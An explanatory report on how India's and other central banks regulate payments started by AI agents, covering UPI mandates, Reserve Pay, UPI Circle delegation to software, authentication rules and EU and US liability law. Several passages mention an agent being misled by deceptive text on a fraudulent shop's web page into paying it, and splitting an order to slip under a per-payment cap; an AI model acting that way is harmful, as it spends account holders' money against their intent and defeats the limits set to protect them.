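# How payment regulators in India, the UAE, Nigeria and Kenya treat autonomous software

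## What changes when software, not a person, starts a payment?

Payment regulators, usually central banks, license the firms that move other people's money and set the conditions for doing so. Most payment rules were developed for a person who picks up a phone or card to buy something and proves who they are. Software has been starting payments without that person for decades, through standing debits and subscriptions, and regulators have rules for those. They are now working out how the rules apply to AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that acts for a person, such as by buying something. The central banks of India, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and Kenya all face that question, but their payment systems are quite different.

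### One grocery payment, step by step

A shopper in Bengaluru might buy rice and vegetables for 900 rupees (about $9.50) and pay by phone. The payment would run over the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment network, which links bank accounts through many competing apps.

A payment begins with an instruction. The shopper opens a payment app, scans the grocer's printed code, types in 900 and picks an account. The app now has an instruction with a payee, an amount and a source of funds, but nobody has yet checked that it is genuine.

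The next step is authentication, the check that the payer is who they claim to be. The shopper types a PIN, and their bank compares it with its record. Other systems use a one-time code or a fingerprint instead.

The bank then authorises the payment, meaning it approves it after checking the balance, the spending limits and any signs of fraud. To lawyers, however, an unauthorised payment is one the payer never agreed to, even if the bank approved it. Disputes over losses usually depend on this legal meaning.

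In clearing, the next step, the network carries messages between the shopper's bank and the grocer's bank and adds up what each bank owes the others. In settlement, the banks pay those sums through their accounts at the central bank. On UPI, the grocer sees the 900 rupees within seconds, but the banks settle later in batches.

Only the instruction and the authentication require a person, and machines have long handled the rest. When the shopper types the PIN with "900 rupees" and the grocer's name on the screen, the PIN proves identity and is also evidence that the shopper wanted this particular payment. There was little reason to separate these two functions when a person was at the keypad. Ikigai Law's *FinTales March 2026* (2026), a newsletter from an Indian law firm, likewise notes that traditional payment systems are designed for a human decision-maker at the point of transaction and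 collect that person's consent through a PIN, a one-time code or a biometric check.

### Push, pull and three older ways to leave the person out

The grocery payment is a push payment, in which the payer tells their own bank to send money. In a pull payment, the payee's side asks the payer's bank for money, and the bank pays because the payer gave permission earlier. Direct debits are pull payments, and so are card payments, where the shop's bank sends a request to the bank that issued the card.

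Pull payments are easy to automate because the payer doesn't have to do anything when the money moves. The danger is that the payee takes too much or keeps taking money after the payer has cancelled. A push payment normally needs the payer's PIN or fingerprint each time, so to automate it, someone has to hand over those credentials or find a substitute.

Regulators have long accepted three arrangements in which some step of a payment happens without the person. The most familiar is the mandate, a permission the payer gives once for later payments within stated limits, such as an electricity company's monthly collection of its bill. A mandate usually fixes the payee, and often the schedule and the largest amount. In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that administers the main federal rules on electronic transfers, treats a monthly bill payment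 as preauthorised if it goes out "without further action by the consumer", but not if the customer has to key in an instruction each month (CFPB, 2016).

A delegate is a second person with power to pay from the account, such as a teenager with a parent's card or an employee with a purchasing card. In UPI's version, UPI Circle, the account holder sets the limits. A delegate has far more freedom than the holder of a mandate, but is a person the account holder knows and can question afterwards.

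In third-party initiation, a firm that does not hold the payer's account sends the payment order to the bank that does, using an application programming interface (API). An API lets one firm's software send instructions to another's. For example, a checkout page offers "pay by bank", and the customer approves the sum in the bank's own app before the money moves. The customer normally still approves each payment or sets up a mandate. The UAE's broader version, called service initiation, also covers requests such as investment orders.

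### What an AI agent adds

Suppose the Bengaluru shopper tells an AI agent to keep the kitchen stocked and spend no more than 2,000 rupees a week. The agent detects that the rice is running low, compares shops, chooses what to buy, where and when, and pays. The account holder may see none of those choices before the money leaves the account. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, cited a source who expected groceries to be among the first uses of AI agents on UPI.

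Instructions to an agent vary in how much they leave open. Ikigai Law gives two examples: pay the electricity bill if it is below 3,000 rupees, and buy the cheapest flight to Delhi tomorrow. The first is a mandate with a condition attached, and an ordinary program could carry it out. The second needs interpretation because it doesn't say whether the traveller would accept two stops, a midnight arrival or no room for a suitcase. A human delegate would guess from knowing the traveller, or would call and ask. An AI agent may ask too, but each question takes up time that the agent was meant to save the traveller.

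An AI agent therefore combines the standing permission of a mandate, the discretion of a delegate and, often, the API access of an outside firm. Limits designed for mandates prevent only some of the possible errors and fraud. A cap of 2,000 rupees blocks an order for 20,000, but it does not stop the agent from spending 1,900 rupees on the wrong goods or paying that amount to a fraudulent shop whose web page contains text written to mislead the model.

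Evidence is also a problem. At a November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned US payments company, panellists discussed how banks could check what a shopper had delegated to software. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In the grocer's shop, the PIN gave the bank that evidence. With an agent, the bank's records may show only that the customer once granted a permission. The bank does not hold the conversation with an AI company in which the customer made the actual request.

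### Who holds power over a payment

The central bank licenses the other parties. It decides how strong authentication has to be and which payments may go through without it.

The payment scheme operator runs the network and writes its technical and business rules, under the regulator's oversight. For UPI, this is the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). If a network's technical rules provide no way to mark a payment as coming from an AI agent under a particular permission, banks cannot tell the agent's payments from the customer's own.

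The account-holding institution, a bank or a mobile money provider, keeps the customer's money, performs the checks, and can refuse a payment. Customers usually complain to it first.

A UPI app cannot move money without the bank's approval of each debit, but it controls which features its customers get. Google Pay and PhonePe together carried about three-quarters of UPI's volume in August 2026, according to the Deccan Chronicle story. A new permission for AI agents would therefore reach relatively few people if neither app offered it.

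An AI company has no settled role among these parties. It might work through an existing app, get a licence as a third party, or log in as the customer, in which case the bank may not know it is involved.

### The four countries

India has by far the largest network of the four. UPI handled 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, around 824 million a day, worth a total of 31.13 trillion rupees (roughly $330 billion), according to NPCI data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). AI companies find the network attractive because its payments are small and frequent, the kind that people might hand to software first. In the first half of the year, UPI accounted for 86.7 per cent of the country's payments by number but only 9.6 per cent by value, and the average payment was 1,297 rupees (about $14), according to Reserve Bank of India figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment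 transaction volumes* (2026).

The UAE's central bank owns much of the country's payment infrastructure as well as regulating it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one central bank subsidiary, Al Etihad Payments, runs the instant payment platform Aani, and another, Nebras, runs the hub through which licensed outside firms reach customers' accounts. A layer called Al Tareq supplies the screens on which customers give consent. Aani launched only in 2023 and serves a country of about 11 million people, less than a hundredth of India's population.

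Classifications differ on whether the UAE is an emerging market. The World Bank, which sorts countries by national income per person, puts it in the high-income group. MSCI, whose stock indices guide many investment funds, lists it as emerging, based largely on the size of its stock market and how easily foreigners can trade there. The International Monetary Fund also counts it among emerging and developing economies. The UAE belongs in a comparison of countries outside the US and EU, but what its central bank can afford to build is a poor guide to what Nigeria's or Kenya's can.

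Nigeria's main network for instant transfers is NIBSS Instant Payment, which has linked bank accounts since 2011 and carries billions of transfers a year. Its operator, the Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System, is owned by the country's banks and the Central Bank of Nigeria, which is also the regulator. Nigerians use these transfers in shops and markets much as Indians use UPI.

Kenyans rely heavily on mobile money, which they hold and send by phone, usually without a bank account. The dominant service is M-Pesa, launched in 2007 by the telecoms company Safaricom, with more than 30 million customers in Kenya. Safaricom operates the scheme, provides the customer's account and makes the app, although banks hold the underlying funds in trust. The central bank can therefore reach most of the market through one company, whereas in India hundreds of separate firms fill these roles.

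In Nigerian and Kenyan payment law, "agent" means a person or a shop. These cash agents take deposits and pay out cash for a bank or mobile money provider, often from a kiosk that also sells groceries. Rules that make a provider liable for its agents' acts, or cap what an agent may handle in a day, concern these shopkeepers. Such rules may offer a useful analogy for software, but the shared word alone does not make them apply to it.

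### The EU and US baseline

Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a company that initiates payments from accounts held elsewhere needs authorisation from a national regulator. Banks must accept an authorised company's payment orders without requiring a contract with it. The customer's bank must still apply strong authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity, unless an exemption applies. For a remote payment, that check must tie the approval to a specific amount and payee, which is difficult when an AI agent has not yet chosen the shop.

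Two new laws will replace the directive. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that a third directive, PSD3, covers licensing and supervision. A Payment Services Regulation covers users' rights, authentication and open banking (the rules that let outside firms reach bank accounts with the customer's consent). Payment initiation firms keep their right to access accounts.

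The agreed text of the regulation, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), excludes technical services from the definition of a payment service if the supplier never holds the money. Technical services include the screens that collect payment details but not payment initiation, so an AI company's position would depend on whether it only supplies the interface or places the order itself. The regulation also excludes some payments through a "commercial agent" who negotiates or concludes purchases for only the buyer or only the seller. This is a third meaning of "agent", from civil law, and it is unclear whether a company running a shopping agent for buyers could qualify.

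None of this is law yet. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted both texts on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, with Parliament's second reading still to come. Member states get 21 months from PSD3's entry into force to write it into national law, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, so the new licensing rules would take effect in late 2028 at the earliest.

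The United States has no federal licence for payment initiation, but Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers out of their bank accounts. Credit cards fall under a separate law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, such as a card and its PIN. If a relative or co-worker with the card spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until they notify the bank, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary.

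It is unclear how this applies to an AI agent. If an agent resembles the relative with the card, the consumer pays for its mistakes. But the exception refers to a person, and software is not a person. If the agent is the consumer's tool, the consumer may have initiated the transfer, in which case the protection would not apply. Lande (2026), writing for a US law firm, warned in *New Reg E Liability* that AI tools could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, calls the Act's application to such payments uncertain.

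The CFPB had not resolved the point by late 2026. Venable (2026), another law firm, lists a planned change to Regulation E in the agency's spring agenda, but it concerns prepaid accounts and is at an early stage. The agency is also rewriting its open banking rule, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reports that it wants to let banks charge outside firms for access to customer data. Meanwhile, at least one large bank is relying on its own terms. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank told customers in November that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money. The 1978 Act bars contracts that waive a consumer's rights under it, so how far such a term is enforceable depends on the same unresolved question about Regulation E.

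## How does India let apps and standing permissions move money?

Google Pay and PhonePe handle most UPI payments, but neither company is a bank. They start payments from accounts that other firms hold, an arrangement India built into UPI years before anyone proposed connecting an AI agent to it. Since 2019 the Reserve Bank of India has also had rules for recurring debits that don't require the customer to act each time.

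### The app and the bank behind it

The shopper in Bengaluru might keep their money at State Bank of India and pay the grocer with PhonePe, which does not hold the deposit. NPCI's *Guideline on usage of UPI API’s* (2020) describes the network's members as the users of its APIs, including when they serve customers of third-party apps. An outside app such as PhonePe therefore needs a sponsoring bank to pass its messages to UPI. The ending of a UPI address often identifies that bank. An address ending in @ybl belongs to a PhonePe user whose payments go through Yes Bank, and one ending in @okaxis belongs to a Google Pay user served by Axis Bank.

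Outlook Business' *UPI Just Got Quicker With NPCI's New Guidelines Now in Force* lists four roles in a UPI payment besides NPCI: the payer's bank, the payee's bank and a payment service provider on each side. The sponsoring bank is the payer's provider. For the 900-rupee grocery payment, PhonePe prepares the instruction and gives it to Yes Bank, which forwards it to NPCI. NPCI asks State Bank of India to debit the shopper's account. After the debit, NPCI tells the grocer's bank to credit the grocer. The shopper types the PIN on a page that NPCI's software displays inside the app. The software encrypts the PIN, so PhonePe and Yes Bank never see it.

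The app and the account are separate, so a customer can use two apps with one account. The customer can also link accounts at several banks to one app, as KPMG's *Unified Payments Interface (UPI) Information Security Compliance Framework 2025* (2025) notes.

Unlike a payment initiation firm in the EU, an Indian app has no licence of its own and no legal right of access to customers' banks. It needs NPCI's approval and a bank willing to sponsor it. According to KPMG, UPI firms must also pay for and pass a security audit before they join and every year afterwards. An AI company that wanted to start UPI payments under its own name would have to meet all these requirements, or work inside an app that already did.

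### Two factors for every payment

In September 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued Directions on authentication, which payment firms had to follow by 1 April 2026. The Directions require at least two distinct factors for every domestic digital payment, unless it is on a list of exemptions. A factor is a customer credential, which can be something they have, know or are. On UPI, the two factors are the customer's registered phone and their PIN.

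Except when a customer uses a card in person, at least one factor must be dynamic, meaning the proof sent with the payment is unique to that transaction. A one-time code for a single purchase qualifies, unlike a saved password. The factors must also be independent, so that stealing one does not weaken the other. Unlike the EU rule, the Indian rule does not explicitly require the proof to be tied to a particular amount and payee.

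The issuer, which is the bank or other firm that maintains the account the money leaves, is responsible. It must compensate the customer "in full without demur" for any loss from a payment that broke the Directions. This protects a customer whose bank skipped a check, but not one who passed both checks while a fraudster on the phone told them what to type.

The Reserve Bank of India listed six exemptions from the second-factor requirement: small contactless card payments, recurring payments after the first, some prepaid products such as gift cards, road tolls, small offline payments, and travel bookings on corporate cards. Payments by AI agents are not among them, but the Reserve Bank can add to the list at any time without rewriting the Directions.

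Until it does, an agent has no credentials of its own, because the Directions define authentication as a check on the customer. An agent that controlled the customer's phone and knew the PIN could pass both checks, but the bank would record an ordinary payment by the customer, wrongly taking the PIN as evidence that the customer had entered it.

### The E-mandate Framework, clause by clause

Of the six exemptions, the one for recurring payments allows the most automation. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), known as the E-mandate Framework, sets its rules. The framework replaced eight circulars, took effect on 21 April 2026, and covers recurring payments by card, prepaid instrument and UPI. The UPI version, AutoPay, dates from 2020.

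Besides AutoPay, NPCI runs the National Automated Clearing House, through which lenders, insurers and electricity companies collect standing debits from bank accounts under a mandate. The E-mandate Framework does not apply to the Clearing House.

A customer registers each mandate once, and the bank must validate an additional factor of authentication (AFA) at registration. AFA is the Reserve Bank's term for the second check on a digital payment. On UPI, the customer completes it by entering a PIN. The first debit also needs AFA, but the bank can combine it with registration. Every mandate has a validity period, and the customer can change that period or cancel the mandate at any time with AFA.

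The amount of a mandate may be fixed or variable. If it is variable, the bank must let the customer set a maximum for each debit. Someone whose electricity bill runs between 1,400 and 2,600 rupees might set 3,000, and would then have to pay a 3,400-rupee bill separately.

At least 24 hours before each debit, the bank must send the customer a notice with the merchant's name, the amount, the date and time, the mandate's reference number and the reason for the debit. The customer chooses whether this notice comes by text message, email or another channel. Using AFA, the customer can opt out of that one debit or of the whole mandate. After the debit, the bank sends a second notice with similar details and instructions for making a complaint. The customer pays nothing for the mandate.

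Banks may pay up to 15,000 rupees (about $160) per debit without an additional factor of authentication (AFA). The limit is 100,000 rupees (about $1,060) for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. Customers must authenticate every debit above these limits.

The timelines below show two monthly UPI mandates that a customer sets up on the same day, one below the general ceiling and one above it.

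| Date in 2026 | Video service, 1,200 rupees a month | Coaching course, 18,000 rupees a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The customer enters the PIN once. The bank registers the mandate and pays the first 1,200 rupees. | The customer enters the PIN once. The bank registers the mandate and pays the first 18,000 rupees. |
| 30 June, 8 a.m. | The bank sends notice of the next day's debit. | The bank sends notice of the next day's debit. |
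| 1 July, 9 a.m. | The bank pays. The customer has done nothing. | The bank pays because the customer has entered the PIN again. |
| 1 July, just after | The bank sends a second notice, with instructions for complaining. | The bank sends a second notice, with instructions for complaining. |
| 31 July, 8 a.m. | The bank sends notice of the August debit. The customer opts out of it, using the PIN. | The bank sends notice of the August debit. The customer overlooks it and the request for a PIN. |
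| 1 August | No money moves. The mandate stays in place for September. | No money moves. The course provider has to chase the customer. |

If a customer ignores every message, payments for the video service continue but payments for the course stop. If the 18,000 rupees for the course were an insurance premium instead, the payment would go through without a PIN, because the PIN requirement depends on the type of payee as well as the amount.

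The Framework limits the size of each debit but not the number of debits. The heading of its eighth clause mentions a "velocity check", the industry's term for a limit on how often payments can occur, but the clause sets only the rupee ceilings. For protection against frequent debits, customers rely on the schedule in the mandate and the notice before each debit.

The notice requirement has one exception, which is the closest the Framework comes to letting software act on its own judgement. A mandate can top up a FASTag, the prepaid toll tag on a car's windscreen, or a National Common Mobility Card, used on public transport, without 24 hours' warning. The top-up happens when the balance runs low, which can be mid-journey. The software chooses only when to pay. The payee and purpose never change, and the money goes into a balance that the customer will spend on tolls or fares. India had issued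 nearly 119 million FASTags by December 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026).

An AI agent that buys groceries from whichever shop is cheapest could not work under an ordinary mandate, because each mandate names a merchant and the notice would delay each purchase until the next day.

### Reserve Pay

Reserve Pay removes the wait. In December 2022 the Reserve Bank announced a UPI function called "single block and multiple debits", which NPCI now offers as Reserve Pay. The customer sets aside a sum for one merchant and approves it with a PIN. The money stays in the customer's account, but the customer cannot spend it elsewhere. The merchant then takes payment in pieces as it delivers, without a PIN each time, until the sum runs out or the reservation expires. The bank releases whatever is left.

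A customer might reserve 2,000 rupees with an online grocer. Orders of 640, 480 and 590 rupees leave 290, so a fourth order for 700 fails unless the customer approves more. Under a mandate with a 2,000-rupee maximum, the grocer could take up to 2,000 rupees on every scheduled date. Unlike a mandate, the reservation caps the customer's total loss. It also lets the merchant know the money is there before sending out a delivery.

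NPCI caps the sum a customer can reserve through Reserve Pay. The customer also has to pick the merchant in advance, so an agent using a reservation could choose what to buy but not where. Shopping across five stores would take five reservations, each tying up money that might never be spent. Neither the E-mandate Framework nor the list of six exemptions mentions Reserve Pay. Its later debits presumably rely on the PIN that the customer entered at the start.

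### Too many automated queries

UPI carried 228 billion payments in 2025, nearly six times as many as in 2021, according to the Reserve Bank of India. The network also handles many requests that move no money, such as checking a balance or confirming that a payment went through. Four major outages hit UPI between March and May 2025. NPCI traced them to banks calling the API for checking a transaction's status too often and too fast, according to BOOM's *NPCI Rolls Out New Limits On UPI Balance Checks, Among Other Guidelines*. At the time, banks could send an unlimited number of queries, according to Kawale and Panda's *NPCI Issues 2 Circulars on API Usage* (2025).

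NPCI responded with a circular in May 2025 covering ten APIs, which Kawale (2025), in *NPCI Steps Ups UPI Vigil to Prevent Disruptions*, described as an effort to protect the core network from stress. The limits took effect that August. Khanduri (2025), in *NPCI Guidelines On UPI And API Usage*, sets them out:

- An app may check a user's balance 50 times a day and fetch the list of linked accounts 25 times.
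- Whoever checks a payment's status has to wait 90 seconds before each check, and may check three times in two hours.
- AutoPay debits may run only before 10 a.m., between 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., or after 9.30 p.m. Each debit gets one attempt and up to three retries.

NPCI can fine firms that break the rules, restrict their access to APIs or stop them from signing up new users. BOOM reports that banks must also hold back API calls that no customer has started during peak hours.

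The limits suit subscription payments, which can go out at 7 a.m. as easily as at 7 p.m., better than they suit AI agents. Fifty balance checks a day is about one every 29 minutes, and an agent that checked the balance before each small decision could use them up by midday. The distinction between calls that a customer starts and calls that software starts is a harder problem. If a customer asks for something in the morning and the agent checks the balance for it at 7 p.m., it is unclear which kind of call that is. If it counts as the software's, the agent has to wait in the queue during the hours when people do most of their shopping.

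### Debits that customers did not expect

Late in 2025, users of UPI AutoPay began reporting recurring debits they had not authorised and mandates they could not cancel, and some cases went to cybercrime authorities. The Reserve Bank asked NPCI to examine the rise in complaints, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026), which cites a report in the newspaper Mint. NPCI had already met apps, payment gateways and some merchants in December to discuss whether gaps in the process for creating mandates, or the design of the screens, had contributed.

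Screen design is a plausible cause. The sample screens in NPCI's *UPI AutoPay Brand Guidelines* show the customer the mandate's start date, end date and frequency. After the customer presses "confirm", the PIN page shows that they are sending 1 rupee. Anyone in a hurry could take that for the whole transaction. The next debit would then surprise them, even though every check in the E-mandate Framework had worked as designed and a valid PIN was on record.

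Until recently, customers also had trouble finding their own mandates, because one set up in PhonePe did not show up in Google Pay. UPI's members endorsed access across apps in January 2025, according to NPCI's *Abridged Minutes of UPI Steering Committee Meeting held on 24th January 2025* (2025). NPCI did not tell apps to let users see all their AutoPay mandates in one place until June 2026, as Punjabi Jagran's *UPI Autopay* (2026) reports. A person who forgets three subscriptions is likely to lose track of permissions given to an AI agent that pays irregular amounts at irregular times. When a customer authorises an agent, the bank also cannot tell from a valid PIN whether the customer understood the screen.

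### Slowing people down

The Reserve Bank of India's larger worry in 2026 was fraud in which the victim sends the money. Its discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), published on 9 April, describes losses from account takeover as negligible. In most cases fraudsters deceive or frighten people into paying. Reported digital payment frauds rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and their value rose from 5.5 billion rupees to 229 billion (about $2.4 billion). Two-factor authentication does not help against such fraud, because the real customer supplies both factors.

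The paper proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of 10,000 rupees or more. The payer's bank would debit the account provisionally, and the payer could cancel within the hour. Transfers above that threshold made up about 45 per cent of reported fraud cases and 98.5 per cent of the money lost. Payers could exempt a trusted payee or an urgent transfer from the delay, but the paper acknowledged that a fraudster could talk a victim into doing this.

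People aged 70 and over and people with disabilities would need a trusted person to approve transfers above 50,000 rupees, though they could opt out. Any bank customer would get a kill switch to disable all digital payments from their account at once. The paper also proposed capping the money coming into an account at up to 2.5 million rupees a year, unless the bank had seen proof that the customer needed more. The cap was aimed at the "mule" accounts through which fraudsters move stolen funds.

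The Reserve Bank kept only part of this in the draft rules it published on 23 November 2026. It dropped the mandatory delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Approval by a trusted person would be voluntary for every customer and would not apply to UPI transfers, merchant payments or recurring mandates. The Reserve Bank kept the kill switch as a "stop switch". Yadav, in *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts*, reports that it would block payments the customer starts, new mandates, and registration of the account on a new UPI app. Digital payment channels on new accounts would be off by default. Comments close on 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would apply from July 2027, according to MK, in *RBI draft*.

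### Do the safeguards work against automation?

The Reserve Bank mostly leaves payments by apps and standing permissions alone. The April paper exempted merchant payments and mandates from both the delay and the trusted-person check. The stated reasons were that banks and payment firms have already vetted merchants, and that card and payment networks can usually reverse a disputed sale. Had the delay become law, a person sending 12,000 rupees to a cousin would have waited an hour, while a 12,000-rupee AutoPay debit to a gym would have gone straight through. The Reserve Bank regards a permission someone gave calmly last month to a known business as safer than an instruction they are giving now, possibly with a fraudster on the phone. This is reasonable for subscriptions, and it favours software that pays known merchants within fixed limits.

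The same exemptions weaken the customer's control over automated payments. Under the E-mandate Framework, debits are not subject to "any other limits / controls set by the customer", so if someone caps their daily spending at 5,000 rupees, a mandate can still debit 14,000. The stop switch would also leave existing mandates running. This makes sense for a customer who has lost a phone and does not want their insurance to lapse, but much less for one whose AI agent has started making unwanted purchases. If the agent paid through mandates, the debits would continue after the customer pressed the switch, until they cancelled each mandate separately, with a PIN each time.

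Fraud monitoring may also flag legitimate agents. The 2025 Directions let banks add checks based on a payer's location, device and past behaviour, and India's Supreme Court has pressed banks to suspend transfers that do not fit a customer's history, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). Payments by an agent running on a server in another city and buying from shops the customer has never used would look a lot like fraud. The AutoPay rules provide no way to mark a payment as coming from an approved agent.

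Customers have little reason yet to expect compensation for an agent's mistakes, although new rules on liability for fraudulent transactions apply from January 2027 (Fox Mandal, *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions*, 2026). For purchases that leave some choice to the software, NPCI has turned to UPI Circle and a planned Unified Agent Protocol for AI agents. The protocol was on hold by September 2026 while NPCI worked on safeguards (Business Standard, *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards*, 2026).

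## How far has India gone towards letting AI agents pay?

A small number of people in India can already ask an AI agent to order dinner and pay for it over UPI. In the trials so far, the agent has paid through UPI Circle or Reserve Pay, neither of which was originally designed for AI. NPCI's system for AI agents, the Unified Agent Protocol, was due to launch in September 2026, but the Reserve Bank had not cleared it.

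### Lending an account to a relative

UPI Circle lets an account holder authorise someone else to pay from their account. NPCI aimed it at people who still relied on cash because they did not manage money through an account of their own, according to its *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024). The delegate doesn't need a bank account. Shaktikanta Das, then the Reserve Bank's governor, launched the feature in August 2024 at Global Fintech Fest, an annual Mumbai conference that NPCI helps organise.

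Under partial delegation, a teenager in a shop can scan the code and enter the amount, but the payment goes through only after a parent enters their PIN. The usual UPI limits apply because the parent approves every payment. Under full delegation, the teenager can complete payments alone, up to 5,000 rupees (about $53) at a time and 15,000 rupees a month, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024).

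The parent does not enter a PIN for a fully delegated payment. The teenager has to unlock the UPI app with a passcode, a fingerprint or their face. The system still checks that a particular person is present, but that person is now the teenager spending the parent's money.

To add a delegate, the account holder scans a code or enters a UPI address, then picks the person from the phone's contact list. Apps may not accept a phone number typed in by hand, which makes it harder for a fraudster to dictate one over the phone. For the first 24 hours, the delegate can spend at most 5,000 rupees under either form of delegation. An account holder can have up to five delegates, and a delegate can act for only one account holder. The account holder sees every payment in the app and on the bank statement, and can withdraw the delegation at any time.

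NPCI also gives these payments their own purpose code and sends a file with the delegate's details to the account holder's bank and to the providers behind both people's apps. The bank can therefore tell the teenager's payments from the parent's.

### Watches, cars and software

NPCI's circular OC 201-B, issued on 8 October 2025, let account holders name a device or a program as the delegate. The publicity focused on connected objects. Inc42's *NPCI Announces Four New UPI Launches During GFF Day 2* (2025) describes cars that pay for fuel or charging, and watches and refrigerators that pay without the owner's phone. But the circular also covers "software profiles", and Dubey's *UPI on Internet of Things* includes AI-based ones among the examples. Khaitan & Co, an Indian law firm, considers the circular a foundation for payments by chatbots such as ChatGPT.

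NPCI kept the full-delegation limits of 5,000 rupees per payment, 15,000 rupees a month, and 5,000 rupees in total during the first 24 hours. An account holder can link up to five devices or programs, each with its own monthly limit, so together they could spend 75,000 rupees (about $790) a month.

Some of the other conditions are stricter than those for relatives:

- A device or program may pay only merchants, and only within India. Merchants received 63.5 per cent of UPI payments by number in June 2026, according to Outlook Business' *India Plans AI-Powered UPI Payments Framework Through Unified Agent Protocol*.
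- NPCI must approve each type of device or software. It had not published a list of approved types when Khaitan & Co and Dubey wrote, so developers could not tell whether their products would qualify.
- The account holder's phone and the device must be physically close together when the customer links them.
- The permission lapses if the device or program goes unused for six months.
- NPCI opened the software feature to a limited group of users first, and would widen access once it had validated the system.

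Dubey adds that banks may enable only "paid software profiles", which probably excludes people on an AI service's free plan.

The proximity rule makes sense for a watch or a car, because it stops a thief in another city from pairing one with a victim's phone. An AI agent running in a data centre has no obvious location. The rule presumably applies to the laptop or phone on which the customer uses the agent, but NPCI seems to have written it for physical objects.

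Software cannot provide a fingerprint, so the circular relies on identifiers. The bank that brings an AI app onto the network must review the app's security and confirm the customer's mobile number with a one-time code. The bank also records an ID for the device or for the customer's profile on the app, and checks that ID with every payment. The customer's bank must check it again before debiting the account.

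These checks can establish that a request came from the program the customer linked, which should block a stranger's program. They do not help when the linked program has misinterpreted an instruction or acted on a fraudulent web page, because its ID is still correct.

It is also unclear how the IDs fit with the Reserve Bank's authentication Directions, which require two factors for most payments, at least one of them unique to the transaction. An ID that never changes is unique only to the device, so it cannot be the transaction-specific factor. Dubey says the customer's bank also verifies "authorisation credentials", which may meet that requirement, depending on what they are.

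### A month of groceries under the limits

Suppose a household in Bengaluru links an AI agent to its account at 9 a.m. on 1 March and lets it buy groceries from any shop that takes UPI. Suppose also that the monthly limit follows the calendar month.

| Date | What the agent tries to buy | Result | Spent in March (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 10 a.m. | Rice, flour and oil for 3,200 rupees | The payment goes through. | 3,200 |
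| 1 March, 6 p.m. | Cleaning products for 2,400 rupees | The payment fails, because the first day's total would be 5,600 rupees. | 3,200 |
| 2 March, 11 a.m. | The same cleaning products | The payment goes through. | 5,600 |
| 8 March | Fruit and vegetables for 1,900 rupees | The payment goes through. | 7,500 |
| 13 March, noon | Food for a birthday party, 5,600 rupees | The payment fails, because it is above 5,000 rupees. | 7,500 |
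| 13 March, 12.05 p.m. | The same food as two orders, for 3,000 and 2,600 rupees | Both payments go through. | 13,100 |
| 16 March | Home-made pickles from a neighbour, 300 rupees | The payment fails, because the neighbour is not a merchant. | 13,100 |
| 20 March | Milk, eggs and lentils for 1,700 rupees | The payment goes through. | 14,800 |
| 24 March | Vegetables for 650 rupees | The payment fails, because only 200 rupees remain. | 14,800 |

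For the last week of March, someone in the household has to pay for the vegetables with a PIN or link another AI agent, which would have its own 15,000-rupee limit.

The limits stop four purchases that the household wanted, but they would not catch a wrong or overpriced one.

The birthday order shows that the cap on single payments does little against software, because a program can split an order in seconds where a person might find it a nuisance. Neither Khaitan & Co nor Dubey mentions a limit on the number of payments. After the first day, a fraudulent shop that had deceived the agent could take the full 15,000 rupees in three payments, possibly before anyone in the household looked at a phone. The monthly cap therefore provides most of the protection, and 15,000 rupees is a lot for many families to lose.

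### Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and a gold app

NPCI demonstrated shopping through an AI chatbot at the 2025 Global Fintech Fest, on the day it issued the circular. Users found and ordered goods through AI platforms such as Google's Gemini, according to FinTech BizNews' *Agentic AI-Based IoT Payment With UPI Demonstrated* (2025). NPCI described the feature as a pilot and called it an Internet of Things (IoT) payment, a term that refers to everyday objects with a network connection. The label suggests that the feature relied on UPI Circle's new delegation to devices and software.

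Another pilot announced at the festival put payments inside ChatGPT. MIT Sloan Management Review's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India's Agentic Payments Pilot* reports that NPCI ran it with OpenAI and Razorpay, an Indian payments company. Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank were among the first banks to take part, and the online grocer Bigbasket was an early merchant. The pilot used UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, so a customer could authorise the assistant once and let it buy within set limits. Electronic Payments International describes it as a private beta that the partners planned to move to full production over the following months.

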